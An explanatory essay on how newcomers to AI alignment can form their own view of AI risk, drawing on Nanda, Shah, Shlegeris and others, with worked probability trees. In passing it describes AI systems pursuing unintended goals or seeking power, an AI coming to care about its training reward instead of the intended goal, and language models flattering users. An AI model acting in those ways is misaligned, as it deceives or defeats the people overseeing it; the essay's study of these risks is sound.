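# Forming your own view of AI risk as a newcomer to alignment: the advice and its critics

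## What newcomers are told, and what "inside view" means

Newcomers to AI alignment soon hear that they should form an "inside view". This means their own model of why advanced AI may be dangerous and which research would help, based on reasons they can state and check themselves. The alternative is to work on a problem because more experienced people say it matters.

Alignment is the research field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Many people join it out of concern about existential risk, meaning a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* describes a version of this risk in which future systems able to outsmart humans act in ways that nobody intended. A person ordering an obedient AI to do harm is a separate problem. Researchers have responded with several lines of work, called agendas, each with its own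 account of the problem and of what would help. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what a trained neural network is computing internally. Others prove theorems about idealised agents, or study how to train models on human feedback. The agendas' leading advocates disagree, so a newcomer can't choose one simply by following the field.

AISafety.info's *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?* calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, policymakers and grantmakers, and for anyone else who makes strategic decisions about AI risk. The reasoning is that people without a mechanistic picture of how things could go wrong or well may spend effort on projects and training that don't matter, or even do harm despite good intentions. The site's careers guidance considers it crucial that researchers think independently because alignment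 is a young field, its members hold diverse opinions about the technical problem, and many avenues probably remain unexplored.

One site is weak evidence of what a whole field tells newcomers, but newcomers' own accounts agree with it. Neel Nanda, who went on to work on interpretability, kept hearing the message while entering the field in roughly 2020–2022, and nearly gave up because of it. Newcomers were still hearing a milder version in the autumn of 2026. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects tips mainly from one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Several people there said that a beginner wants to update their views as fast as possible, and needs to hold some views before they can update them. This is much less demanding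 than AISafety.info's advice, since a beginner would need only a rough guess that experience can correct, rather than well-grounded models.

### The vocabulary

Suppose a student expects AI to match people at most intellectual work by around 2040. She thinks progress depends mostly on computing power, has an estimate of how much more is needed, and has looked at how quickly companies are adding it. She has an inside view of AI timelines, which are estimates of when such AI will arrive. Her friend says 2030 because well-informed people say 2030, and alignment researchers would commonly call that an outside view. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of conversations with people in the field, used "inside view" this way, asking participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others.

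The difference is always a matter of degree. The student very likely took her figures on chip production from somebody else. Nobody is an expert in all of chips, economics, machine learning and international politics, so every view of timelines relies partly on trust. People differ in how much of the argument they can explain before they reach the part they take on trust.

Deference means adopting someone else's judgement, or moving towards it, because of who holds it. The student defers if she learns that a forecaster she respects says 2030 and shifts her own date to 2034 without hearing any reasons. Some people defer by averaging the opinions of everyone who seems informed, while others pick one person and believe what that person believes. *Epistemic deference*, a short web essay, reserves the term for something close to the second practice and points out that it can take a person far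 from the consensus. The essay also suggests that people no longer need to defer once they know the "full story", which includes the reasoning behind the rival positions as well as the favoured one.

After deferring, the student has two dates to keep track of. Her independent impression is still 2040, which is what she would believe on her own reasoning if she set aside whether others agree. Her all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions, is 2034. Her independent impression can take account of other people's arguments, but not of the mere fact that they hold their opinions.

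*Independent impression*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias. Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for what each person thought before taking everyone else's views into account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed "independent impression". Gregory Lewis later arrived separately at the same distinction, between credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered". The economist Robin Hanson raised a difficulty early on. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another dimly remembers doing so years ago, it isn't obvious which of them has an impression of their own and which merely has a belief. Philosophers have another name for the same state of mind. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person who accepts that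 the experts are probably right, but whose original judgement still seems correct to them, as "inclined" towards that judgement.

The last term is the gears-level model: a model with connected parts, so that changing one part changes specific predictions. The picture behind it is a box of interlocking gears. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so anyone who can see most of them can say which way a hidden one must be turning. LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, a glossary entry on a forum where alignment researchers do much of their public arguing, repeats three tests that a writer called Valentine set out in 2017:

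- If the model makes a prediction and the prediction fails, how much else can one infer from the failure?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables is different?
- Could someone who forgot the value of one variable work it out again from the rest?

The student's model of timelines does fairly well on these tests. If companies start adding computing power at half the rate, her date has to move later, and she can say roughly how much later. "AI is moving fast, so probably 2040" gives the same date but passes none of the tests. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, adds that this kind of model also makes predictions about a system's internal workings, which can turn out false even when the model gets all the visible behaviour right. Valentine also warned that having gears is not the same as being a good model. Models can have other virtues, and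 many things are hard to model this way in practice.

### An older meaning, with the opposite reputation

A newcomer who looks up the terms will find a literature that treats the inside view as a mistake. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. The members privately wrote down how long they thought the draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this all along, yet his own estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years to finish.

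Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting the "inside view" and the "outside view". The inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the chapters already written and the obstacles in sight. The outside view ignores most of these and starts from the record of similar cases, called the "reference class". Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and makes a more general argument. A big project can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely for a planner to foresee, and the record of past projects already reflects their combined effect. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts in general, because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

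Philip Tetlock's forecasting research supported similar advice. Good Judgment, the company he co-founded, teaches forecasters to begin by asking how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) summarizes results from the volunteer forecasting project that won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Trained volunteers recorded which parts of their training they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes had an average Brier score, a measure of error, of 0.17, while the next-best technique averaged 0.26. This is a correlation, and questions with an obvious comparison class may have been easier. The questions were also mainly about geopolitics, a few years ahead at most. Tetlock recommended starting with the outside view and then adjusting it using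 the inside view.

People have disputed for two decades whether any of this applies to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) shared with a mailing list Kahneman and Lovallo's conclusion that, given equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Hanson then asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky replied, according to LessWrong's entry on the two terms, that the experiments concerned cases very similar to earlier ones. Students who expected to finish essays ten days early, but finished only one day early, could have checked when they finished previous essays. The invention of the internet has no such close precedent. One person compares it to agriculture and another to television, each claims the outside view,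 and they have no way to settle which comparison is right. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". The objection is a good one for AI that surpasses people, since there are no past cases of it, and it probably helps explain why a community preoccupied with that prospect came to think more highly of detailed models.

The terms also picked up a second meaning. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the forecasting sense first, then a different contrast, between views that a person reaches purely by individual reasoning and views that also take account of what other people think. This reverses which view is admired, since having an inside view now suggests that a person thinks for themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched and wrote the AI Impacts summary and at first wanted people to use the outside view more, proposed in 2021 that everyone drop both terms. Kokotajlo complained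 that "outside view" had come to mean a base rate, an extrapolated trend, a survey of experts, conventional wisdom or a plain suspicion of ideas that sound like science fiction, and that all of these gained credibility from experiments on base rates alone. Oddly, people often used "inside view" to describe trust in a few admired experts.

The terms survived the proposal. They do less damage once it is clear that two separate contrasts are in play and that they cross. With timelines as the example:

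| | From the details of the case | From the record of similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| On one's own reasoning | The student estimates how much computing power the job needs and when companies will have it. | She collects comparable technologies and counts how long each took to mature. |
| On trust | She adopts the date from a computing-power model because she trusts the person who built it. | She adopts the date of a forecaster who did the counting. |

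When alignment researchers advise newcomers to form an inside view, they mean the top row. Tetlock's results support starting in the right-hand column. A newcomer can do both by choosing a reference class, defending the choice and then adjusting for what is unusual about AI.

### Three questions and four reasons

The advice also leaves open what the view should be about. It could be about whether AI poses an existential risk, which research agenda would do most to reduce that risk, or how to make progress within one agenda, such as which experiment to run next or which result to distrust. AISafety.info's warnings about wasted and counterproductive effort apply mostly to the choice of agenda, but a beginner who hears only "form your own view" may well assume they need a view on all three at once.

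A person can easily have one without the other. An interpretability researcher can have a detailed, hard-won sense of which methods reveal what a network is doing, and still take it on trust that interpretability will help to prevent a catastrophe. A policy adviser may have thought hard about whether the danger is real and have no opinion on any experiment. The two also rest on different evidence. Experiments fail within days or weeks, and the researcher learns from the failure, whereas nobody can run a trial to find out whether AI more capable than people would bring about a catastrophe.

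Nanda gives four reasons for wanting an inside view:

- Truth. Having an impact requires accurate beliefs, and people who rely on others may trust the wrong ones.
- The community's health. People who think for themselves may notice ideas and errors that others miss. They also help to prevent information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that many agreeing voices carry little information.
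- Motivation. It is hard to keep working on something one doesn't believe in.
- Research quality. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they need a sense of what is really going on in order to make them well.

Nanda ranks motivation first, research quality and "impact" tied for second, and the community's health last by a wide margin. "Impact" is not one of the four headings, but it seems to stand for truth, since Nanda introduces accurate beliefs as a means of having an impact. Nanda describes the ranking as personal and says that the weight on motivation in particular reflects individual psychology and will vary from person to person.

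## How a newcomer builds a model of AI risk, step by step

*Evolution of my AI safety threat models* describes a realisation in June 2025, four years after its writer first heard about AI safety. The writer had assumed they could say concretely what the threats were, but found that they couldn't. They then wrote a list, which took about ten minutes.

Finding out how much of such a list one can explain takes much longer, and several researchers have described how they do it. Nanda (2022) gives the fullest instructions in *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, including four exercises, each with a five-minute timer. Nanda treats the five minutes as a minimum, enough to build some momentum.

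### Splitting one claim into several

Nanda calls the basic move "zooming in". A person starts from a broad claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together support it, and then does the same to each of those. His example is the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He splits the claim into four:

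1. AGI will probably arrive within the next 50 years.
2. If people create AGI, by default it will probably want to cause an existential catastrophe.
3. If AGI exists and wants this, it will probably succeed.
4. People can do things today that make such a catastrophe less likely.

"Want" is used loosely here. The usual worry is that an AI would have some other goal and could pursue it better with people out of the way.

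The newcomer's first exercise is to split up a question of their choosing, such as whether deep learning can produce AGI without further breakthroughs, or whether the world could agree not to build it. The result won't explain much at first. Nanda describes his own four claims as smaller black boxes that replace one big one. He counts this as progress because there is always another box to open and it is easy to see how many one has opened. The claims are probabilistic and each is conditional on the earlier ones, so a newcomer can keep a claim in the tree without being certain of it.

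Another exercise is to break one premise of the argument into smaller claims. In the slides for a workshop, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, Nanda divides "AGI within 50 years" into three. The first is that an arbitrarily good language model would be as intelligent as a human. The second is that current techniques will keep improving with more computing power and data, because of "scaling laws", the regular way in which models have improved as developers made them bigger. The third is that there will be enough computing power to reach that level by 2070. A beginner can investigate these claims more easily than the original one, for instance by reading the research on scaling laws or asking whether predicting text extremely well really amounts to intelligence.

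The last exercise is to pick a claim and list as many counter-arguments as possible, going for quantity, and only then to keep the ones that hold up. Nanda recommends it even for claims that don't seem doubtful. The slides list four against the claim that AGI would by default want something catastrophic:

- Nobody has an economic incentive to create a dangerous system.
- Smaller accidents, or "warning shots", will come first.
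- Alignment will be easy.
- AGI won't be an agent, so it won't want anything.

The newcomer revises the tree to include the counter-arguments that hold up. Some lower a probability, while others reveal an unstated assumption, in this case that AGI will be an agent.

Nanda's earlier post, *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, gives a longer version. The newcomer opens a blank document, sets a timer for an hour and writes out the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. When they run out of things to write, they go back over whatever seems confusing or dubious, write down every counter-argument they can think of, and start again.

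### Marking what rests on trust

However far a person expands the tree, they eventually reach claims they accept because someone else does. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later became Nanda's manager at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a comment on Nanda's advice. Shah would say he has an inside view on "bio anchors", a method of forecasting AGI that uses the human brain to estimate the computing power needed. But he has never looked into the data behind Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and relies on others for it.

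Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, borrowed a way to keep track of such claims from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose a mathematician plans to prove C by proving A, then that A implies B, then that B implies C. To check that these steps would establish C before she has proved them all, she can write "sorry" in place of any step. Lean treats that step as proved and checks the rest. She can begin with one "sorry" for the whole proof, split it into three, and replace each with a real argument when she has one.

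Shlegeris suggests treating "is it good to work on AI safety?" in the same way, and knowing where the sorrys are. One might be "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so". Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. The person can keep the same beliefs, but they now know more precisely what outside information should change their mind, such as news that Bostrom has changed his.

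Lean rejects a plan whose steps don't establish the conclusion, but nobody has a checker like that for an argument in English about the future, so a missing step may never show up as a "sorry". Shlegeris missed steps in the argument that first convinced him, which was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal, that it isn't clear how to pick a good goal for it, and that working on this might therefore be valuable. He later noticed several hidden assumptions. AI might instead become powerful gradually, which makes the route to extinction less clear. Something equally drastic, such as nanotechnology or a totalitarian state that relies on new technology, might come first. And useful technical work might be too hard before anyone knows how AGI will be built.

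Shlegeris thinks there are good answers to all of these, and he still accepted the conclusion ten years later. He thinks his mistake was to treat a proof sketch as a proof. A sketch indicates the kind of reason why something might be true but leaves out details that a mathematical proof would have to cover. It can be quite reasonable to believe something because of a sketch, but people who don't realise they only have a sketch may repeat the argument where it is irrelevant, or fail to notice when an objection should change their minds.

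### A worked example

The student who expects human-level AI by around 2040 can now build a small tree. She gives each of Nanda's claims a probability, assuming the claims above it are true. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above are true | What she bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: AGI comes within 50 years | 0.8 | Her own model of computing power, with chip figures on trust |
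| Goals: by default, it wants something catastrophic | 0.4 | Arguments she has read and half remembers |
| Success: it gets what it wants | 0.5 | "Sorry": she trusts people who have thought about it |
| Remedy: people can do something now to lower the risk | 0.5 | "Sorry": the researchers she has met believe it |

The probability that all four are true is the product, 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08. This is the chance that the danger is real and that something can be done about it now. Her probability that AGI of this kind will cause a catastrophe if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it is higher, at 0.16, because it multiplies only arrival, goals and success. Whether 0.08 is high enough to build a career on depends on how much good the work would do and what else she could be doing, neither of which is in the tree.

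She has to decide which claim to expand. Becoming certain about arrival would only raise the total from 0.08 to 0.10, whereas certainty about goals would raise it to 0.20. The claim about goals is also one she can't explain very well. The objection that AGI might not be an agent gives her a way to split it:

- Agency: AGI pursues goals across many situations (0.8).
- Mismatch: if it does, its goals include some that lead to catastrophe, whatever its developers intended (0.5).

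These multiply to 0.4, so the total doesn't change. She has her own reasons for the agency figure, because she has watched AI systems work through long tasks. For mismatch, she notices she is repeating a sentence from a talk, so she marks it "sorry" and spends a week reading about it. She comes to think that in many cases smaller accidents would come first and developers would learn from them, so she lowers her figure for mismatch from 0.5 to 0.3. Goals becomes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the total falls by the same proportion, two-fifths, to 0.048.

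She also needs to reconsider her figure for remedy, because she chose it assuming that everything above it was true. The catastrophes that remain are now mostly ones where the accidents never came or nobody learned from them. If she thinks today's research is less likely to help in those cases and lowers remedy to 0.4, the total falls again, to about 0.038.

None of this makes the final figure reliable. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he refuses to state his probability of catastrophe or his timelines in public. He thinks that people anchor too much on what someone prominent says, and that the exact numbers wouldn't change much about what the field should do. The exercise is useful to the student because she has found the step she couldn't explain.

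Trees also help people locate a disagreement. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, November 2026) reproduces a short exchange among researchers that began with three claims. The first, at about 90 per cent, was that on the vast majority of inputs, today's AIs try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend. The second, at about 80 per cent if the first is right (72 per cent for both), was that this will remain true up to early superintelligences. The third was that misalignment would still carry a more than 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, because of the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he stopped agreeing at the third claim, since he thought most of the risk came from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. Within a few lines, the two had found what looks like a crux, a claim that would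 change one's conclusion if one changed one's mind about it.

An online tool described in *We made a map of the doom debate* automates the search. Users put their own probabilities on a tree of ways AI could cause disaster, see how sensitive their total is to each assumption, and compare their answers with other people's. Beginners don't have to split up the claims themselves, although much of the learning may come from doing that.

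### Understanding a view before judging it

The student's weakest entry was a sentence she took from someone else. To improve it, she has to find out what that person meant, and the remaining exercise in Nanda's list is meant to help her do that. She reads a piece that interests her while taking rough notes, then spends at least five minutes summarising its key points and the assumptions behind them. For example, a mathematician writing about AGI may assume that the main thing missing is clever ideas. Nanda guesses that summarising doubles the time and gives ten times the value.

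While she does this, she doesn't yet decide whether she agrees. Nanda thinks it is extremely hard to understand and evaluate at the same time. People accept something that feels obvious and miss its flaws, or they dismiss a strange idea before they have seen its merits. So she takes the writer's assumptions as given and asks what follows from them. If a step looks doubtful, she adds "this claim is actually valid" to the list of assumptions and carries on. She evaluates the argument afterwards, but Nanda recommends finding at least one point of agreement before disagreeing. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* sets the harder target of knowing one writer's work well enough to predict their answer to a new question.

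Shah couldn't picture someone who understood another person's view well enough to predict how new evidence would change it, yet couldn't evaluate it. Nanda gave his own understanding of short timelines as an example. He could see how everything followed if the scaling laws continued to hold, but not why people expected them to. Shah answered that this was a part of the view that Nanda didn't understand, and that the difference was mostly semantic. That seems right, because both were describing a tree with a "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing proof) in it, and the practical advice is the same, which is to mark the gap rather than pretend to have filled it.

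In conversation, Nanda mainly relies on paraphrase. He asks a researcher a lot of questions, summarises their view in his own words, and asks them what is wrong or missing. The student might say to the speaker whose sentence she borrowed, "You think many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't tell which one they've got. Is that it?" Correcting this is much easier for the speaker than explaining the whole subject from the beginning. Paraphrasing also makes her listen, and it exposes her confusion, because it is awkward to say aloud what one doesn't understand. People who can't paraphrase on the spot can write up the conversation afterwards and send it for comments.

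By 2025 Nanda was also doing this with language models. He told 80,000 Hours that asking a model to summarise a paper is too passive, because it is hard for readers to tell whether they have understood the summary. He prefers to summarise the paper to the model in his own words and ask for feedback. Models tend to flatter their users, so he suggests telling the model that a friend wrote the text and wants brutally honest criticism.

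By default, Nanda asks researchers why, concretely, their research direction reduces existential risk from AI. He also asks where they most disagree with other researchers and why they aren't working on some alternative. The answers may show that someone chose a direction because it suits them or because they enjoy it, which calls for a different conversation from one about what matters most. Akash, who interviewed safety researchers to form a stronger inside view, prefers a more demanding question, which asks researchers to imagine that their entire research programme succeeds, then explain what happens next and how it helps us get aligned AI. Akash looks for signs that the person has thought seriously about the question, not for a right answer. When Shlegeris asked one safety researcher a similar question, the researcher said they hadn't really thought about it.

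But a vague answer doesn't prove that the work is useless. In another 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said that safety people love asking how, concretely, something will lead to good outcomes, but that predicting the future is pretty hard. He is most convinced by a simpler argument for interpretability, which is that people are probably safer if they understand a potentially dangerous thing. He then gave specific uses, such as testing models before release, monitoring them in use and working out what went wrong after an incident. A newcomer who hears only the simple argument can write it down and mark the missing steps.

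### Proposing a plan and breaking it

A person can have a detailed tree about whether AI is dangerous and still have little idea of what would help. Langosco (2023), in *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, describes a way to practise on the second question. Scientists usually develop judgement by trying things and seeing them fail. Nobody can do that with AGI, which didn't exist when Langosco was writing, so the player looks for failures in written plans instead, alternating between two roles. As builder, they write a plausible story of how humanity avoids extinction or disempowerment by AGI. A paragraph is enough, and the plan can be political as well as technical. As breaker, they add as much detail as possible to the part that seems weakest and look for one or two flaws that would make the plan fail.

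Langosco's example starts with an oracle, a system that only makes predictions. The builder reasons that an oracle would be useful and profitable, and that it would have no reason to act against anyone because it doesn't act at all. The breaker imagines that a company builds one, but six months later a competitor builds an AGI that does act in the world and causes a catastrophe. The plan didn't include a way for the oracle to prevent this. The builder then proposes that people use the oracle to predict whether a rival's research will end in disaster, and to find out how to persuade the rival to stop. The breaker can now attack this new plan. After enough rounds, a plan may depend on so many things going right that it is better to drop it and start over.

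During the exercise, the player relies only on their own understanding and sets aside the thought that cleverer people disagree. They should also believe in the plan before attacking it, since they learn nothing when a plan they never trusted turns out to be bad. Langosco suggests showing the results to other people because of an old rule in computer security that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves.

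The names "builder" and "breaker" come from a technical report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, argues that the two are on the same side. The builder tries not to miss good plans, and the breaker tries not to let bad ones through. A helpful breaker looks for the objection that rules out as many similar plans as possible. It is a good sign for a plan if only fiddly technical objections remain. Demski recommends playing builder/breaker on the whole problem for a while before choosing a part of it to work on. Alignment researchers have a list of recognised sub-problems but no agreed plan that fits them together, so someone who picks one can't be confident that solving it would help.

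In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), tsvibt told beginners to play on full proposals five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might take five proposals and find where they fail, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and find where those fail. tsvibt assumes that every beginner already defers to others on many important questions and has to "un-defer" gradually. tsvibt also says that the advice is not a consensus and comes without evidence.

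One commenter on Demski's post worried that the game gives objections too much weight. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. A breaker will point out that the AI may come to care about the reward and not about diamonds. A player who takes this as decisive abandons simple reward training for something far more complicated, then abandons that too, and ends up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter preferred to ask which training conditions lead to which outcome, and thought that experiments on existing systems could help answer this. Demski replied that a builder may make that argument within the game, and that if people treat objections as fatal, the problem may be how they play.

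Beginners are probably more prone to this, since it is easier to think of an objection than to work out whether it holds. The commenter's remedy has also become more practical. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers were starting to see real examples of problems they had once only hypothesised. Someone who finds a theoretical flaw can now sometimes check whether anyone has observed it.

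### What a tree leaves out

Shah liked the exercises but doubted that splitting claims is a good way to build an inside view from scratch. In his comment on Nanda's advice, he agreed that how large a tree a person can build before having to defer is a good measure of how detailed their view is. But the right split is hard to find, and a beginner's first two levels will be bad and will change over time. Even experienced people disagree about these levels. Shah said that he and Shlegeris would break down the case for working on AI safety differently. He finds trees more useful for extending a view that is already fairly well developed. He expects the upper levels of his own tree to stay mostly the same for a few years, so the claims at the ends of its branches are probably worth investigating.

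The student's tree is built around whether AGI will want something catastrophic, so it has no obvious place for AIs that do what people intend almost all the time but cause disaster through rare exceptions, a possibility Rohan Subramani raised in the November 2026 exchange. She could spend months improving her estimates for agency and mismatch without noticing the omission. She is more likely to find it by comparing her tree with someone else's, which is a good reason to learn several people's views before refining her own.

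Shlegeris has a different reservation, despite his comparison with proofs. For questions about the real world, he often prefers weighing many arguments to calculating the answer from one chain. A long chain is fragile because every step has to hold. Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, have only about a 35 per cent chance of all being true. If a conclusion instead has three separate arguments behind it, each sufficient on its own and each with an even chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 87.5 per cent. That calculation assumes the arguments are independent, and arguments about AI risk often aren't, since many of them assume that AGI is coming. Still, the general pattern matches Shlegeris's experience that he often changes his mind about particular arguments, while his broader beliefs shift more slowly.

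Shlegeris thinks it is healthy for researchers to try to trace their work all the way to a good outcome. Jeff Kaufman objected in the comments that much academic research, including a lot of mathematics, consists of playing with poorly understood ideas to see what is going on, and that the best route to safe AI might involve many projects that look unpromising when traced this way. Max Daniel gave the example of squaring the circle, the ancient problem of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. The answer came some 2,000 years later from modern number theory. If everyone working on the problem had needed a story of how their work would solve it, they might have kept drawing constructions and never developed the theory.

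Shlegeris countered with the example of Andrew Wiles, who saw that someone else's recent result might lead to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and worked towards it for seven years. Daniel thought Wiles was an exception, and that even he couldn't have succeeded fifty years earlier because the necessary concepts didn't exist. The disagreement narrowed when Shlegeris explained that the story has to persuade only the researcher, and can be just an approach they think might be useful. A newcomer can meet this modest demand with a tree that still has plenty of sorrys in it.

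### Thinking first or working first

Nanda warns newcomers not to isolate themselves while forming their views. He argues that people form views by doing things, such as spending ten hours on a piece of research, writing it up, hearing criticism and talking to lots of people. His own views developed this way. After university he took a year out and did three internships at different organisations, on mathematical theory, on fairness and bias in machine learning, and on interpretability. He then joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability with Chris Olah, and his views became clearer over the next few months. At first, AGI had seemed scary to him because intelligence is important and smart people were worried. Later he could explain how training might produce a network with goals of its own and a reason to seek power, but he still took a lot on trust, including whether AGI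 would arrive at all and whether deep learning would produce it.

Shah had the opposite experience. In response to Nanda's advice, he wrote that his own views seemed to have come from months shut away in his room thinking about safety, while reading other people's work and talking with fellow graduate students who were also trying to understand the problem. He did some safety research at the time but thinks it was mostly irrelevant to the view he formed. He argues that working on a topic gives a person a view of that topic, so someone who trains models on human feedback will learn about human feedback and its difficulties. Experiments can't settle whether AGI threatens humanity, so the only way to practice on that question is to think about it.

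In reply, Nanda said he finds long stretches alone hard and exhausting, and his advice might not suit everyone. Two people's recollections aren't enough to settle the matter, especially since both went on to successful careers in the field. Someone who spent months alone and reached no conclusions is less likely to write about it. But Shah's explanation fits both histories. The clearer views Nanda gained at Anthropic were mostly about interpretability and what it might be good for, and daily work can correct views of that kind.

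The right order depends on what the newcomer has to decide. Someone choosing between research agendas needs an overall view, and a first job in one agenda will teach them only part of it. Nanda suggests spending about 10 per cent of one's time on strategy and high-level thinking in the long run, and more early on, when big career decisions are near. Shah thinks it is also pretty reasonable to pick an area on trust and then build a view of that area alone.

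## What a researcher gains from having their own model

Shah thinks researchers need an inside view, meaning their own model of AI risk, because it lets them do better research. A newcomer can spend months building such a model and still hold less accurate beliefs than someone who copied an expert. Nanda had called truer beliefs the obvious reason to form an inside view, but argued that this reason is weaker than it looks. Shah replied that truer beliefs were the wrong reason to start from.

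Research is meant to extend human knowledge, which takes more than holding the most probable belief on every question. A newcomer who adopts the experts' opinions may be right more often, but adds nothing to what the field knows. Shah takes no side on whether deferring or thinking for oneself leads to more accurate beliefs, because he considers that debate mostly irrelevant to doing good research.

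### Alice and Bob

Shah illustrated this with an example he had written earlier. Bob wants to get into alignment and trusts the judgement of Alice, an expert in the field, so he asks her what would be most valuable to work on. She says it is probably the robustness of neural networks, roughly how well they keep working when their inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool them.

Alice hopefully has a detailed model of how alignment could fail and a sketch of some solutions. She finds one cluster of solutions especially promising, and "robustness" is the closest word she has for it. But there are many ways to make a network more robust. Bob could protect an image classifier against tiny changes to its input images, or make a chatbot behave consistently in situations that never came up in training. Alice's sketch may depend on only one kind of robustness. If Bob starts a project straight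 away, Shah expects him to improve robustness in a way she didn't mean and that is useless for alignment.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who posts as tsvibt, describes the general problem in *Dangers of deference* (2022). An opinion taken on trust lacks the detail that produced it, so it can't guide someone's actions well or help them respond to new evidence. Suppose Bob's method works on small networks and fails on large ones. Alice could say whether this is a technical nuisance or a reason to abandon the whole approach, but Bob couldn't, because he has only the word "robustness" to go on.

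Shah would have Bob first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk from AI, and start a project once he has a satisfying answer. This way, Bob can use Alice's experience to decide what to think about without having to adopt her conclusion.

Bob may think it over and conclude that impact regularization, which means discouraging an AI from having large side effects on the world, is more valuable than robustness. Alice has more experience, so if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. But he has to choose a project, and Shah gives rough odds for each. Bob has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of making valuable progress on robustness, because he doesn't share Alice's model of how it would help, and perhaps a 50 per cent chance on impact regularization, which he understands.

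Bob can expect to achieve 1% of the value of progress on robustness if he works on that, or 50% of the value of progress on impact regularization if he works on that instead. Robustness is the better choice only if progress on it is more than 50 times as valuable as progress on impact regularization. Shah thinks the ratio is probably smaller than that, so Bob should work on impact regularization even though he would bet on Alice.

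Shah chose the percentages to make a point, and the break-even figure is just one divided by the other. It changes a lot under other assumptions:

| Situation | Chance on robustness | Chance on impact regularization | Robustness must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's figures | 1% | 50% | 50 times as much |
| Bob reads Alice's papers first | 5% | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Newcomers rarely succeed at anything | 1% | 5% | 5 times as much |
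| Both of these | 5% | 5% | the same |

The 50 per cent looks generous for a beginner in a field where experienced people disagree about what progress is. At lower odds, Bob's trust in Alice starts to matter. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that she has picked the better direction. Suppose also that the better direction is equally valuable whichever it is, and that the other is worth nothing. Progress on robustness is then worth nine times as much to him, on average, as progress on impact regularization (0.9 against 0.1). A factor of nine is enough in the last two rows of the table but not in the first two. For the factor to reach 50 on these assumptions, he would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that she has picked the better direction.

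So the example gives Bob a good reason to follow his own model only if understanding a project makes him many times more likely to succeed at it. This seems plausible when he works alone from a one-word recommendation, but less so for a well-specified task, such as repeating a published experiment on a newer model. His understanding also can't make a worthless direction valuable. Nanda had already pointed out that people can do good research in some areas of AI safety without making a catastrophe any less likely.

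Shah added that if Alice is available to mentor Bob, he can carry out her agenda, which would probably have more direct impact than either of the other projects. She no longer has to fit her model into one word, because she can keep reviewing his plan and telling him when he is solving the wrong version of the problem. When Nanda said he knew people who did great safety work without an inside view, Shah agreed that such people exist on projects where a mentor has one, but he couldn't immediately think of any who did great independent research. Nanda agreed with most of this and said he had undersold the value of an inside view to people who want to lead alignment research.

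### Ten researchers with ten views

Nanda had earlier made a different argument for commitment, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*. Suppose there are ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't tell who is right should give each view a 10 per cent chance of being right. Nanda thinks the newcomer will still get much more done by picking one researcher at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on their agenda. He considers this much better in expected value, even if only one of the ten is right.

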